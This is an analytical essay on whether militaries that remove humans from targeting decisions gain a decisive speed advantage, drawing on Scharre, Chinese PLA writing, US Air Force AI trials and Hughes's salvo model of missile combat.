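# Machine-Speed Weapons and the Incentive to Be First to Remove Humans from Targeting Decisions

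## What is the claim that the first side to remove humans wins?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human action. Navies and armies have had limited versions since at least the 1980s, mainly to shoot down missiles that arrive too fast for a crew to deal with one by one. Since about 2016, officers, officials and analysts, many of them American or Chinese, have argued over whether their use will spread from missile defence to fighting in general. Some claim that the first military to let machines decide when to fire will be so much faster than its opponents that it will win, and that its opponents will therefore have to do the same.

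The claim is that human decisions take time, that saving this time wins fights, and that the winner's lead lasts long enough to be worth having, so rivals must follow. Any of these premises can be false even if the others are true. A person's approval might add ten seconds to an attack that took a day to set up. Shooting faster may matter little in a war that depends on who runs out of shells. A real lead may vanish within months, once the other side has copied the software or found a way to blind it. The later sections examine each premise in turn.

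The size and duration of the first side's lead affect what rival states could agree to. Here, a military delegates when it lets machines decide to fire on particular targets, and holds back when it keeps a human decision in each case. If delegating first brings a large and lasting lead, each side does better by delegating whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual delegation. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise alone to hold back is worth little. If the lead is small or brief, each side may prefer to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. This is an assurance game, in which good information about the other side's weapons may be enough to maintain mutual restraint.

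### What a military hands over

Soldiers call the steps of an attack the kill chain: find a target, identify it, track it, decide, strike, and assess the result. The engagement decision is the "decide" step, the decision to fire on a particular target.

The standard example of a machine making that decision is a warship under missile attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, described it in a December 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A US Navy ship's air and missile defence system has an automatic mode. Once the crew switches it on, the system detects incoming threats and shoots them down by itself, because several missiles may be coming from different directions and nobody has time to consider each one.

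The same ship, with the same radar and interceptors, can show all three of the roles that the literature gives to people. With a human in the loop, the system tracks the missiles and proposes an interception, but launches nothing until an operator approves it. With a human on the loop, the system runs in automatic mode while the operator watches and can veto an engagement. With the human out of the loop, the operator cannot approve or veto in time. The last two cases often differ only in how much time the operator has. An operator with three seconds to understand five tracks and stop the wrong shot has little practical ability to veto it.

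A captain who turns on the automatic mode has still judged that an attack is likely at that time and place, and that anything flying at the ship in a certain way may be shot down. He has given up the decision about each missile. "Removing humans" is a loose name for this because it suggests a war with nobody in charge of anything, and the speed argument requires much less than that.

Militaries have owned such weapons for forty years, but there is rather little evidence about how they perform against a capable enemy. Scharre, in *Ground Robotics*, a slide briefing from the mid-2010s, counted at least 30 countries with human-supervised defensive systems, such as the American Aegis and Patriot. Militaries use these to protect ships and bases, with the crew close at hand. He had one fielded example of an unsupervised weapon, Israel's Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area and attacks radars.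 Israel had sold it to India, Turkey, South Korea and China. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that militaries have seldom run the defensive systems in their automatic modes in actual conflicts, and that Patriot batteries were involved in a couple of friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

Much of what the press calls AI targeting automates only the steps of finding and identifying targets. The software might search drone video, flag a vehicle as a probable rocket launcher and move it to the top of a list, but a person still decides whether to fire. Scharre points out that militaries are automating these tasks piece by piece, much as carmakers added cruise control and automatic braking long before anyone sold a car without a steering wheel. A state that keeps humans in the firing decision can still gain the time the software saves in the search, which may be most of the time there is to save.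 But once the search takes seconds instead of hours, the human pause before firing makes up a larger share of the remaining time, which a commander in a hurry will notice.

Besides speed, the briefing lists loss of communications as a reason to remove the human. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, no operator can approve its strikes. A military might let such a drone choose its own targets to keep it useful, even if every rival had permanently given up autonomous weapons.

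### Where the idea came from

The idea that the faster decision-maker wins is older than military AI. Its usual form comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, who described combat as a contest in which each side repeatedly observes the situation, orients itself (makes sense of what it sees), decides and acts. This cycle is called the OODA loop. Each action changes the situation for both sides. If one side completes the cycle faster, its opponent is still working out a reply to the previous move when the next one comes, so the reply fits a situation that no longer exists. The gap can widen as the fight goes on, because the slower side has to keep starting again.

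Enthusiasts for automation took up that version, though Johnson (2022) stresses in *Automating the OODA loop* that Boyd himself put great weight on orientation, the step of making sense of the situation. In the 2000s the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran a programme called Deep Green, which aimed to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle" by predicting how a battle might develop and offering the commander worked-out options. The commander still chose among them. So Boyd's loop alone does not justify removing the human, since it can equally justify giving the human better tools.

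Chinese officers read closely about Deep Green, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania's study of Chinese-language military writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The study introduced many English readers to the phrase in its title. Kania reported that "certain PLA thinkers" (the People's Liberation Army, China's military) expected a point at which human thought could no longer keep pace with the speed of combat.

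The claim, common in English-language writing, that Chinese military thinkers predict a battlefield singularity rests to a surprising degree on one article by Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college in Nanjing. Chen published it on a Chinese military website in March 2016, and Kania's notes on the idea all lead back to it. Scharre translates the central passage in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Chen expects the pace of combat to rise until it reaches a "singularity", past which people can no longer follow events and have to leave most decisions to "highly intelligent machines". Other Chinese officers may well have thought the same, and Kania cites several on the growing importance of speed.

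Chen's forecast is also milder than its reputation. In Kania's summary of the article, commanders move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", which means they keep ultimate authority but stop taking part in each decision. Machines do most of the fighting, while people remain planners and administrators. The singularity describes how fast combat becomes across the whole battlefield once AI and human-machine integration have spread through it. This leaves open whether the first military to get there would beat the second.

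John Allen, a retired U.S. Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain published *On Hyperwar* in July 2017 in *Proceedings*, the magazine of the U.S. Naval Institute (2017). They noted that "hyperwar" had referred in the Second World War to the many theatres of a global conflict, and they redefined it as a type of conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. At the tactical level, they wrote, this will give "the decisive edge to the side with the more autonomous decision-action concurrency". Husain had a commercial stake in the forecast, because he was chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company, according to C4ISRNET's interview with him, *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017).

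Speed is only one of the advantages that proponents of this claim list. A good part of their case rests on concurrency, meaning that software can direct a great many sensors and weapons at once. A small force can then gather at a weak point, strike and scatter before the defender can reinforce. Machines also do not tire, whereas a person can make only so many decisions before needing rest, and operators can copy what one machine has learned to all the others. A military that keeps humans in targeting decisions would still get some of these benefits. A commander could approve an attack plan and leave the timing and flight paths to software, and the force would still mass and disperse faster than any human staff could arrange.

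Allen and Husain make their argument about speed mostly through a story. In January 2018, a swarm of autonomous weapons overwhelms an American destroyer after a cyber attack has blinded it, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In May 2027, a similar attack hits a destroyer with autonomous defences. Its software detects the intrusion, predicts in under a second that something worse is coming, and alerts the fleet. The captain releases a defensive swarm with a wave of his hand. The ship takes three hits and loses some of its crew but survives, and the captain reflects that the moments that needed a human decision were the ones that nearly sank it.

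The scenario is vivid but weak evidence, since Allen and Husain chose the ending. They also chose the setting where machine engagement has the longest history and the strongest justification, which is defending a ship over open water, within seconds, against incoming munitions. Even there, a man releases the swarm. From this they move to commanders who strike an enemy throughout the depth of his position, and then to speed and concurrency that "consistently overmatch" him across a whole theatre of war. They offer no separate argument that what saves a destroyer in a few minutes also wins a campaign of several months. Husain held to the forecast in an article for NDU Press (2021), the publisher of the US National Defense University, where he again described conflict so automated that it collapses the loop and minimises human control over most decisions.

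### Robert Work's question

Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian from 2014 to 2017, did the most to bring the worry into government. He championed the "Third Offset", a programme to restore America's technical lead through AI and human-machine teams. At a Washington Post event in late March 2016, less than two weeks after Chen's article appeared, he said that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and that it would then have to decide how best to compete. AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) presented this as a hint that American policy could change if less scrupulous enemies built such weapons.

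The Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat* gives a fuller and less simple account of Work's remarks at the same event. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine", he told the audience, except for "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare. He thought other governments might go further for a political reason. Authoritarian regimes might like weapons that act alone because such weapons leave the power to act with a handful of leaders. By this reasoning, a rival might delegate lethal authority even if doing so made it no faster.

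Two months later Work asked a question that people still quote, and Scharre's briefing preserves the wording. If America's competitors "go to Terminators" while American machines are still only helping humans, and the Terminators turn out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad, how would we respond?" Work supposes that the machines decide worse than people and asks whether they might win anyway. This version of the argument rests on speed alone. It is also the version most open to doubt, because a weapon that fires first at the wrong target wastes a missile and reveals its position. Work did not answer his own question. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, came close that August when he said that others would not be as constrained, leaving the United States with "a fundamental disadvantage if we don't" follow.

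The official position throughout 2016 was that machines should make people faster. Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016) reported that Work preferred the comparison with Iron Man, a man inside a high-tech suit, to the Terminator. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* reported that he told an air force conference that year that the aim was to enhance and accelerate human control of forces. He sounded more certain after he left office, telling the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, so "you've got to delegate to machines". Yet in Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021) he said the decisive advantage lay with "the side with the best algorithms", and wanted officers trained to get the best out of both humans and machines. A military could have the best algorithms without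 having the fewest human decisions, or the reverse, so anyone who cites Work for the view that the first side to remove humans wins should specify which of his statements they mean.

### Where the argument stands

Scharre accepts much of the claim. In the December 2025 interview, he expected "strong competitive pressures" on militaries to remove the human in some situations, if not all, and he saw no practical way to limit the speed of war. In the book, he calls the benefit a gunslinger's advantage. Militaries are likely to automate wherever shooting a split second sooner makes survival much more likely, as on a ship under missile attack, but most of what armies do is not like that.

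He is far more cautious about timing than the word "singularity" suggests. He thinks it might take several decades before war moves too fast for people to follow. In the book he judges AI-driven swarming across an entire battlefield "likely decades away, if at all". He did not see the tens of thousands of drones on the front in Ukraine as the start of it, since people steered most of them remotely and the drones were not really working together.

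Scharre's sharpest disagreement with the claim is about the value of going first. He told 80,000 Hours that in most tactical revolutions, finding the best way to use a technology matters more than having it first or having the best version. Armies had to learn how to use tanks, for example. If autonomous weapons follow that pattern, the military that delegates first may only be the first to make serious mistakes, and its rivals can learn from them. But know-how is usually harder to copy than hardware, so a military that did learn to use these weapons well might keep its lead for longer than the spread of the machines alone would suggest. Scharre also concedes that militaries seldom know what works until they fight, so a government could easily act on a wrong guess.

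American writers often assume that China will have fewer scruples. Kania gives that view some support, since she judged that the PLA might be less averse to taking humans out of the loop and found officers openly discussing the possibility. But she found no consensus, and she thought Chinese command culture could both encourage and discourage autonomy. Senior commanders who distrust their subordinates may welcome machines that follow orders, but they also dislike giving authority to anyone, and a weapon that picks its own targets is one more thing outside their control. She thought an imminent move to full autonomy unlikely.

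Later surveys of Chinese writing reach similar conclusions. *The Military Impact of Artificial Intelligence as Seen by the People's Liberation Army* (Iida, 2020), a Japanese study, found that PLA authors expected joint decisions by commanders and AI to become the norm, with unmanned weapons at the front and people in the rear directing strategy and campaigns. Jia and Wang, two civilian scholars in Beijing, agree in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Technology on the Form of War and Its Strategic Significance* (2020) that AI speeds up Boyd's cycle and gives an edge in combat, but they deny that it disturbs the stability that rests on nuclear deterrence or changes the balance between the great powers much.

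In the fullest count, Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, reviewed about 370 articles on military theory published in 2023 by the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper (*Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Of these, 132 dealt with military AI, and 40 discussed its use in decision-making, often with the hope that faster decisions would seize the initiative. Some described a progression in which AI first advises commanders, then writes operational plans, and finally dominates decisions on the battlefield. Others said that current AI cannot replace a commander, that an enemy's deception would corrupt its data, and that unmanned weapons might escape control or start an unintended war. There were also warnings that military operations could move too fast for political leaders in a crisis, and a call to keep humans in the loop. Takagi concluded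 that the PLA knows the dangers well and is betting on the technology anyway.

These newspaper essays show which arguments Chinese officers hear, though they are neither orders nor statements of China's diplomatic position on autonomous weapons. In January 2025 the same paper ran Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Both teach at China's National Defense University, and Hu Xiaofeng designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They ask whether a military can give such a system the authority to fire. They write that the weapons would lose much of their power to deter if the military refused, but that machines would control human lives if it agreed. Rong and Hu favor human control, but they also advise readers to prepare for an adversary's surprise attack with the same technology.

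## How much time does removing the human decision save?

When the steps of an attack happen one after another, the attack takes as long as all of them added together. If the human decision takes time *h* and everything else takes time *r*, removing the decision cuts the total time by a share of *h*/(*h* + *r*). A force that attacks one target after another can then work (*h* + *r*)/*r* times as fast. Removing a ten-second decision doubles the pace if the rest of the attack takes ten seconds, but saves only about 0.14 per cent of the total time if the rest takes two hours.

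The time saved depends on *r* at least as much as on how quickly people think. Part of *r* is computing and staff work, which engineers can shorten. The rest is physical movement, such as aircraft turning and missiles flying, which software does little to speed up.

Suppose a staff needs 19 minutes to work out how to attack a target, and the commander needs one more minute to approve the plan. (The 19 minutes come from an American trial described below, but the commander's minute is invented.) If software then cuts the planning to one minute, approval rises from 5% of the total time to half. Removing the commander's approval would save one more minute, compared with the 18 that the software saved.

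### Reaction time, radio delay and queues

People who say that humans are slow may mean that a person takes time to react, that a radio link delays or loses the person's orders, or that targets pile up because there are too few people to approve them. These delays have different remedies, only some of which involve letting a machine decide to fire.

Reaction time matters most when the enemy's attack limits how long the defender has to respond. For example, a ship's radar cannot detect a sea-skimming missile until the missile comes over the horizon, at a distance in kilometres of about 4.12 × (√*a* + √*b*), where *a* and *b* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. If the radar is at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that distance is just under 28 km. The missile then arrives in about 92 seconds at 300 metres a second, slightly below the speed of sound, or in about 31 seconds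 at 900 metres a second.

Suppose the crew needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the ship takes five seconds to establish a track, and its interceptors average 900 metres a second. Against the slower missile, the approval means the first interceptor meets its target about 17 km out instead of nearly 20 km, and the crew still has almost a minute to try again. Against the faster one, the first interceptor meets its target about 7 km out, eight seconds before the missile would hit the ship. If the interceptor misses, there is no time for another ten-second approval. Without the approvals, the first interceptor meets the faster missile more than 11 km out, and the ship has time for a second shot. The crew could make up part of the difference by approving two shots at once.

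Radio delay affects only weapons that people control from a distance. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer emphasize this delay in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). They write that a weapon that needs no link to an operator avoids the lag between command and response, which gives it "a clear tactical advantage" over a remotely controlled opponent.

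The size of that advantage depends on what the operator is doing. Through a satellite 36,000 km up, a picture takes about a quarter of a second to reach the operator and the command takes as long to go back, so the delay is about half a second before any processing. That is crippling for someone flying a drone by hand in a dogfight, because it affects every movement of the stick, but it hardly matters for someone who only has to approve the attack once. A military can therefore avoid most of the harm from radio delay by letting software fly the aircraft while a person still decides whether it shoots. This fails when jamming cuts the link, as often happens in Ukraine.

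If each approval takes 20 seconds, one officer can clear 180 targets an hour. A list of 1,000 would take that officer more than five and a half hours, and the last target would wait nearly all that time for a 20-second decision. Ten officers would clear the same list in about 33 minutes.

In a continuing battle, delays grow when new targets arrive faster than officers can deal with them. If 240 arrive every hour and a single officer can handle 180, the backlog grows by 60 an hour, and after three hours each new target waits an hour. A second officer is enough to prevent this. Adding officers takes coordination, since they all need the same picture of the battle, the authority to fire, and some way to avoid sending two missiles at one truck. Even so, it is an easier first remedy for a queue than removing the humans.

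### What the US Air Force timed

The US Air Force has published some figures on how much software can speed up military decisions. They come from a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies build tools during each trial, and air battle managers (the officers who direct aircraft in a fight) use them in a simulated battle.

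In the first sprint, in April 2025, the battle managers had to work out which actions were possible, permissible and desirable when they came across something that might call for an attack, a rescue or a resupply. They fought one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. Average decision time fell seven-fold, according to the Air Force's own account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software, which took roughly a week to code, made errors about as often as people did. Because everyone used the software second, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

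The second sprint, that July, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). That is about 300 solutions per problem, more than any commander will read. Commanders probably spend some of the saved time choosing among the options, unless software does that too.

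Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force compared targeting software with human operators in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked, because it might, for instance, pick a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that a human would have to stay in the loop for the foreseeable future to catch such errors. The eight seconds do not include the time a person needs to check the options.

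In the third sprint, in September 2025, the software drew up whole courses of action, including routes, fuel and supporting aircraft. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable, according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

However, the organisers deliberately set problems outside the human participants' normal training and put them under stress, as Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background beforehand, and people forgot parts of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had converted the entire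 package, including spreadsheets, into a form its software could process. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for making an executable plan. If each of the other twelve also took people 19 minutes, the whole plan would take about four hours, and the software would save 7% of that. The Air Force intends to automate more steps, and in May 2026 it linked tools for three of them in a larger trial called MASH.

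MASH has the most bearing on queues. Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a single tasking and could do five or six in that time with the software. This is one officer's estimate, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data analysis was still going on, though "initial trends" pointed to much faster decisions. If Sochia's figure holds up, the Air Force got through about five times as many taskings without removing anybody. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a later sprint in similar terms but gives no times.

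Throughout the series, the Air Force tested software that helped people, and a person made the final decision each time. The published figures do not separate out the time an officer takes to approve a strike, so the drop from 19 minutes to one does not measure the gain from delegating engagement decisions. If anything, it weakens the case for delegation, because it suggests that a military can save a great deal of time on staff work while people still make the decisions.

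### What happened in the dogfights

DARPA replaced the human pilot in its AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, though only in a simulator. Eight companies trained AI agents to fly a simulated F-16. The winning agent, built by a small Maryland firm called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in virtual reality, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

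Speed was part of the reason. The software could adjust its flying almost continuously, while the pilot had to see and respond to each change. But the software had other advantages. It had perfect information about both aircraft, which never happens in a real fight (Aviation Today, 2020). The contest allowed only guns. The pilot had also spent years learning safety rules, such as staying at least 500 feet from the other aircraft, which the software was free to break, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. He lasted longer in each successive round as he tried to learn how his opponent fought. His reflexes are very unlikely to have improved in one afternoon, so at least some of the gap was due to habit. We therefore can't tell from the score how much of the software's advantage came from faster reactions.

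The work then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. The test team flew it 21 times between December 2022 and September 2023 (dates from DefenseScoop, 2024) and changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the AI flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced this as the first such test in the air. Officials would not reveal who won. They said the pilots aboard the X-62A never had to take control from the AI during the preparatory flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the engineers had to add them before anyone flew.

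By April 2026, software had used live data from an infrared sensor to steer the X-62A to intercept another aircraft, in a programme called HAVE HEAT (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such interceptions in eight flights. In the earlier dogfights, people locked on to the target while the AI flew, but in these tests the AI locked on by itself, a spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

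The Air Force has thus automated flying and then tracking, but neither the dogfights nor the interceptions tested what it would gain by automating the decision to fire. Strauss (2024) reports in *Up to Speed* that officials insist on human oversight whenever weapons are involved, and the test aircraft carries safety pilots who can switch the AI off.

### Does one human slow down the whole cycle?

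An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, holds that as long as a person makes the decision, "the cycle runs at human speed". It argues that software can cut the time for observing and orienting to almost nothing but cannot make the person decide faster, so a rival that lets the machine complete the whole loop would be faster by orders of magnitude.

In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose", according to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*. He allowed that a person might watch what the AI was doing, but thought that anyone who tried to intervene would lose as well. By July 2026 he had added a condition. He told a meeting covered in Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) that once the AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, "let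 the AI do it", though "you got to be confident of that". This condition concerns accuracy, so a machine that is much faster than a person could still fail to meet it.

The argument's arithmetic is correct when *r* is close to zero. The Cipher Brief article begins with cyber defence, where *r* is nearly zero because a program can find a flaw and write the repair in minutes, and the repair then waits for a reviewer. But removing the human makes a force even ten times faster only if the human decision takes nine times as long as everything else combined. That is plausible when everything else is computation, but much less so when something has to fly to the target. The article does limit its claim to a specific class of decisions in which speed matters most, a limit Kendall did not set in 2023.

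The same piece cites reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved targets from an AI system called Lavender faster than they could check them. An officer who clicks "yes" every 20 seconds may add delay without adding judgement. A real check, in which someone looks at the evidence and could plausibly say no, might take several minutes. A military could therefore save more time by removing officers who really check targets than by removing those who only click, whose removal would also lose little judgement.

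The value of the time saved depends on the type of fight. Missile defence is the clearest case for delegation, because the physical part of the engagement takes seconds and a salvo immediately creates a queue of targets. The job also suits a machine. Altmann and Sauer point out that these systems sit in one place or on a ship or trailer, fire at objects rather than people, and repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits. Some must stop mortar shells, which leave even less time than most missiles.

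Even here, people can sometimes keep up. During the Houthi attacks on shipping in the Red Sea, four American warships shot down more than a dozen anti-ship ballistic missiles, and their crews often had only seconds to decide whether to engage, CBS News reported. The missiles flew at about Mach 5, according to the American admiral in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*. But the Houthis usually didn't fire many weapons at once. Task & Purpose describes one attack involving the destroyer USS Carney in which twelve drones and two cruise missiles came over ten hours, or one every 43 minutes on average. Navies built the automatic mode for denser attacks, such as the same fourteen weapons arriving within a minute.

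In air combat, most of the time that automation can save is in flying the aircraft. Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous drones to react faster than human pilots and to make turns that no human body could withstand. Remotely controlled drones can make such turns too, because they have no pilot aboard. In a gunfight at close range, the chance to shoot may last a fraction of a second, so software should time the burst. But a person could identify the particular aircraft as an enemy beforehand and authorise the software to shoot it down. After AlphaDogfight, DARPA envisaged roughly this division of labour, with the AI handling the dogfight while the pilot supervises several aircraft. At longer range, the timing matters less. If a missile takes 60 seconds to reach its target, a pilot who spends three seconds deciding to launch it adds 5% to that time.

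Software can also react at machine speed without firing at anyone. Lockheed Martin has prepared software to make the X-62A dodge incoming missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI* describes this as a last-resort means of escape. An air force could automate reactions like this and still have a human decide on every attack.

The queue for human approval becomes a serious problem with drone swarms. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armies have squads, platoons and companies because no commander can give orders to 10,000 soldiers one by one. Software would not need that hierarchy. If 10,000 drones each found a target and each needed a 20-second approval, one officer would need 56 hours to approve them all. A hundred officers would need 33 minutes, but a swarm that requires so many officers is much less appealing. This queue hardly arises in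 Ukraine because people steer most drones individually, but each of those drones needs its own operator.

A commander can save time by approving targets in groups. He might authorise an attack on forty vehicles in a certain valley during the next ten minutes, and let the swarm work out which drone hits which vehicle. If he has seen the forty vehicles and judged them to be the enemy's, he has still decided on each of them. If he orders the drones to attack whatever vehicles they find in the valley, he has delegated the decision. The two orders take about the same time to give, but somebody has to find the vehicles and look at them before the commander can give the first. Delegation saves this time in a swarm attack, and better surveillance would reduce it too.

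At the other extreme, removing the human decision saves little time in strikes on fixed targets. Dropping a 60-second approval before a missile's one-hour flight saves 1.6% of the time from approval to impact, and less if the hours or days of planning are included. Often it saves nothing, because an officer can approve an attack on a bridge on Tuesday for a missile that launches on Thursday. If the missile has a working communications link, the officer can still call it off during the flight. Delay matters much more against a mobile rocket launcher that drives away after five minutes, but a missile that takes an hour to arrive would be too late with or without human approval.

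## When does acting faster decide a battle?

Attacking faster helps a side win only if it reduces the damage the enemy can do in return. In some battles the first strike disables most of what the enemy would have fired back, while in others it does a little harm and the fighting goes on much as before. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, built a simple model of missile battles between warships that shows what makes the difference. He set it out in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992) and published it in a journal as *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (1995).

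### The salvo model

A ship armed with missiles can fire much of its striking power in one salvo. The target fleet shoots down as many of the missiles as it can, and the rest hit. If fleet A fires at fleet B:

*Ships lost by B = (aimed missiles per A ship × A ships − missiles stopped per B ship × B ships) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship*

An aimed missile is one that will hit unless something stops it. A ship counts as lost once it can no longer fight, even if it stays afloat. If the formula gives a negative number, B loses no ships. Swapping the two sides' letters gives A's losses.

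In a simple example, two identical fleets have four ships each. Each ship fires three aimed missiles and can stop two, and two hits disable it. If both fleets fire together, each faces 12 missiles, stops eight and takes four hits, so each loses two ships. If A fires first, B loses two ships before it can reply. B's remaining two ships fire six missiles, and A, which can stop eight, takes no hits. A can then fire again and disable both.

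If each ship can stop three missiles instead of two, all 12 of A's missiles fail and firing first gains nothing. Decoys can have the same effect even when each ship stops only two. If B's decoys leave A with only two aimed missiles per ship, B stops all eight. Unless A has decoys of its own, it then loses two ships to B's undamaged fleet, despite having fired first.

The order of fire matters so much here because a lot of damage arrives at once. Guns did their damage more gradually, so firing first gave a smaller advantage. In 1916 calculations that Hughes reproduces, the American admiral Bradley Fiske assumed that each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing fleet's own. If two fleets start at a strength of 1,000 and one fires first, the other falls to 900 and replies with 90, leaving the first at 910, about 1% ahead.

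Aircraft carriers made the first blow far more valuable. Hughes found that in 1942 the aircraft of one carrier could, on average, put one enemy carrier out of action. At that rate, three carriers facing two would win without loss if they attacked first. If the two attacked first, they would leave the other side with one carrier, which could no longer win. In that year's four big carrier battles, 13 of the 23 carriers engaged were put out of action, and by November each side had one left in working order. But by June 1944, American fighters and anti-aircraft guns had become so effective that Hughes had to add a term for defence to his model to match the results.

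Thomas Beall, a student of Hughes, checked the equations against 14 battles of the two world wars and found them "a fair representation of reality". But Beall used data from the battles themselves, such as which ships fired and how often they hit. Nobody has that data beforehand, and Hughes wrote that no model, however complex, can predict a battle without it. The missile version of the equations has been tested even less. When the Center for Maritime Strategy reviewed the fighting in the Red Sea, nobody had yet tried a mass missile salvo against a naval force.

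Small changes in the inputs can also have a large effect on the result. Anthony Cowden, a retired US Navy captain, works through a larger battle in *Distributed Maritime Operations*. Each side has six ships with eight missiles each. Each ship can defeat six incoming missiles, and 2.64 hits disable it. A fleet that fires first disables 4.55 of the six enemy ships, about three-quarters of the enemy's strength, and stops every missile fired in return. If each ship in the target fleet can decoy one more missile, the damage halves. If each can decoy two more, by the same arithmetic, the fleet takes no damage.

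### How big a lead does a fleet need?

Cowden explains that firing first decides a battle only if A's missiles hit before B launches its own. At 300 metres a second, a missile needs more than eight minutes to fly 150 km. If B already knows where A is, it can fire back as soon as it sees the missiles coming.

B has about 90 seconds of warning against a sea-skimming missile at that speed, according to the horizon calculation in the previous section. An officer who takes ten seconds to approve the reply can still launch it in time, and both sides lose two ships. Against a missile three times as fast, B has about 31 seconds, and a slow approval could prevent it from firing back at all. This is a real argument for delegating the decision, or for authorizing the officer in advance to fire back.

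If B does not know where A is, it cannot strike back, however fast it can act. Hughes therefore put most weight on scouting, the work of finding and tracking the enemy. A fleet gets in the first effective attack mainly by finding the other fleet first. Software that locates the enemy an hour sooner is worth much more than software that cuts ten seconds from the time needed to approve an attack.

The number of ships also matters, and Hughes found no other attribute that helped a fleet as consistently. In his model, a fleet with half as many ships breaks even only if each ship has twice the missiles, defences and ability to absorb hits. A navy would have to know a lot about its next battle before choosing faster decisions over more ships.

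### What do bad decisions cost?

The salvo model partly answers Robert Work's question about machines that decide faster but worse than people. Suppose A delegates targeting to software and always fires first, but the software sends some missiles at the wrong targets, such as decoys or a passing tanker. B leaves targeting to its officers, fires second and wastes no missiles. The results below are for the original four-ship fleets. Fractions represent partial damage, because Hughes assumed that a ship's fighting strength falls steadily as it takes hits.

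| Missiles A wastes, out of 12 | Ships B loses | Ships A loses to the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |

If fleet A fires first, it can waste one missile in six and still lose less than the fleet it attacks, but it loses more if it wastes one in four.

Proponents of speed can reasonably object that the ships in this example are fairly well defended. Suppose instead that each ship has six aimed missiles and can stop only one, with two hits still enough to disable it. A now fires 24 missiles. B stops four, and eight hits disable its entire fleet, so A needs only 12 accurate missiles. A can waste half its salvo and still win without losing a ship. B's better judgement doesn't help, because A disables all of B's ships before B can use it.

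So Work's worry is justified where each side can fire far more than the other can stop or absorb. Hughes called such conditions unstable, and he warned that American warships could absorb few hits compared with the power of their missiles and defences. Under these conditions, a side that makes poor decisions can still win if its lead is large enough. The conditions also give each side an incentive to fire first in a confrontation.

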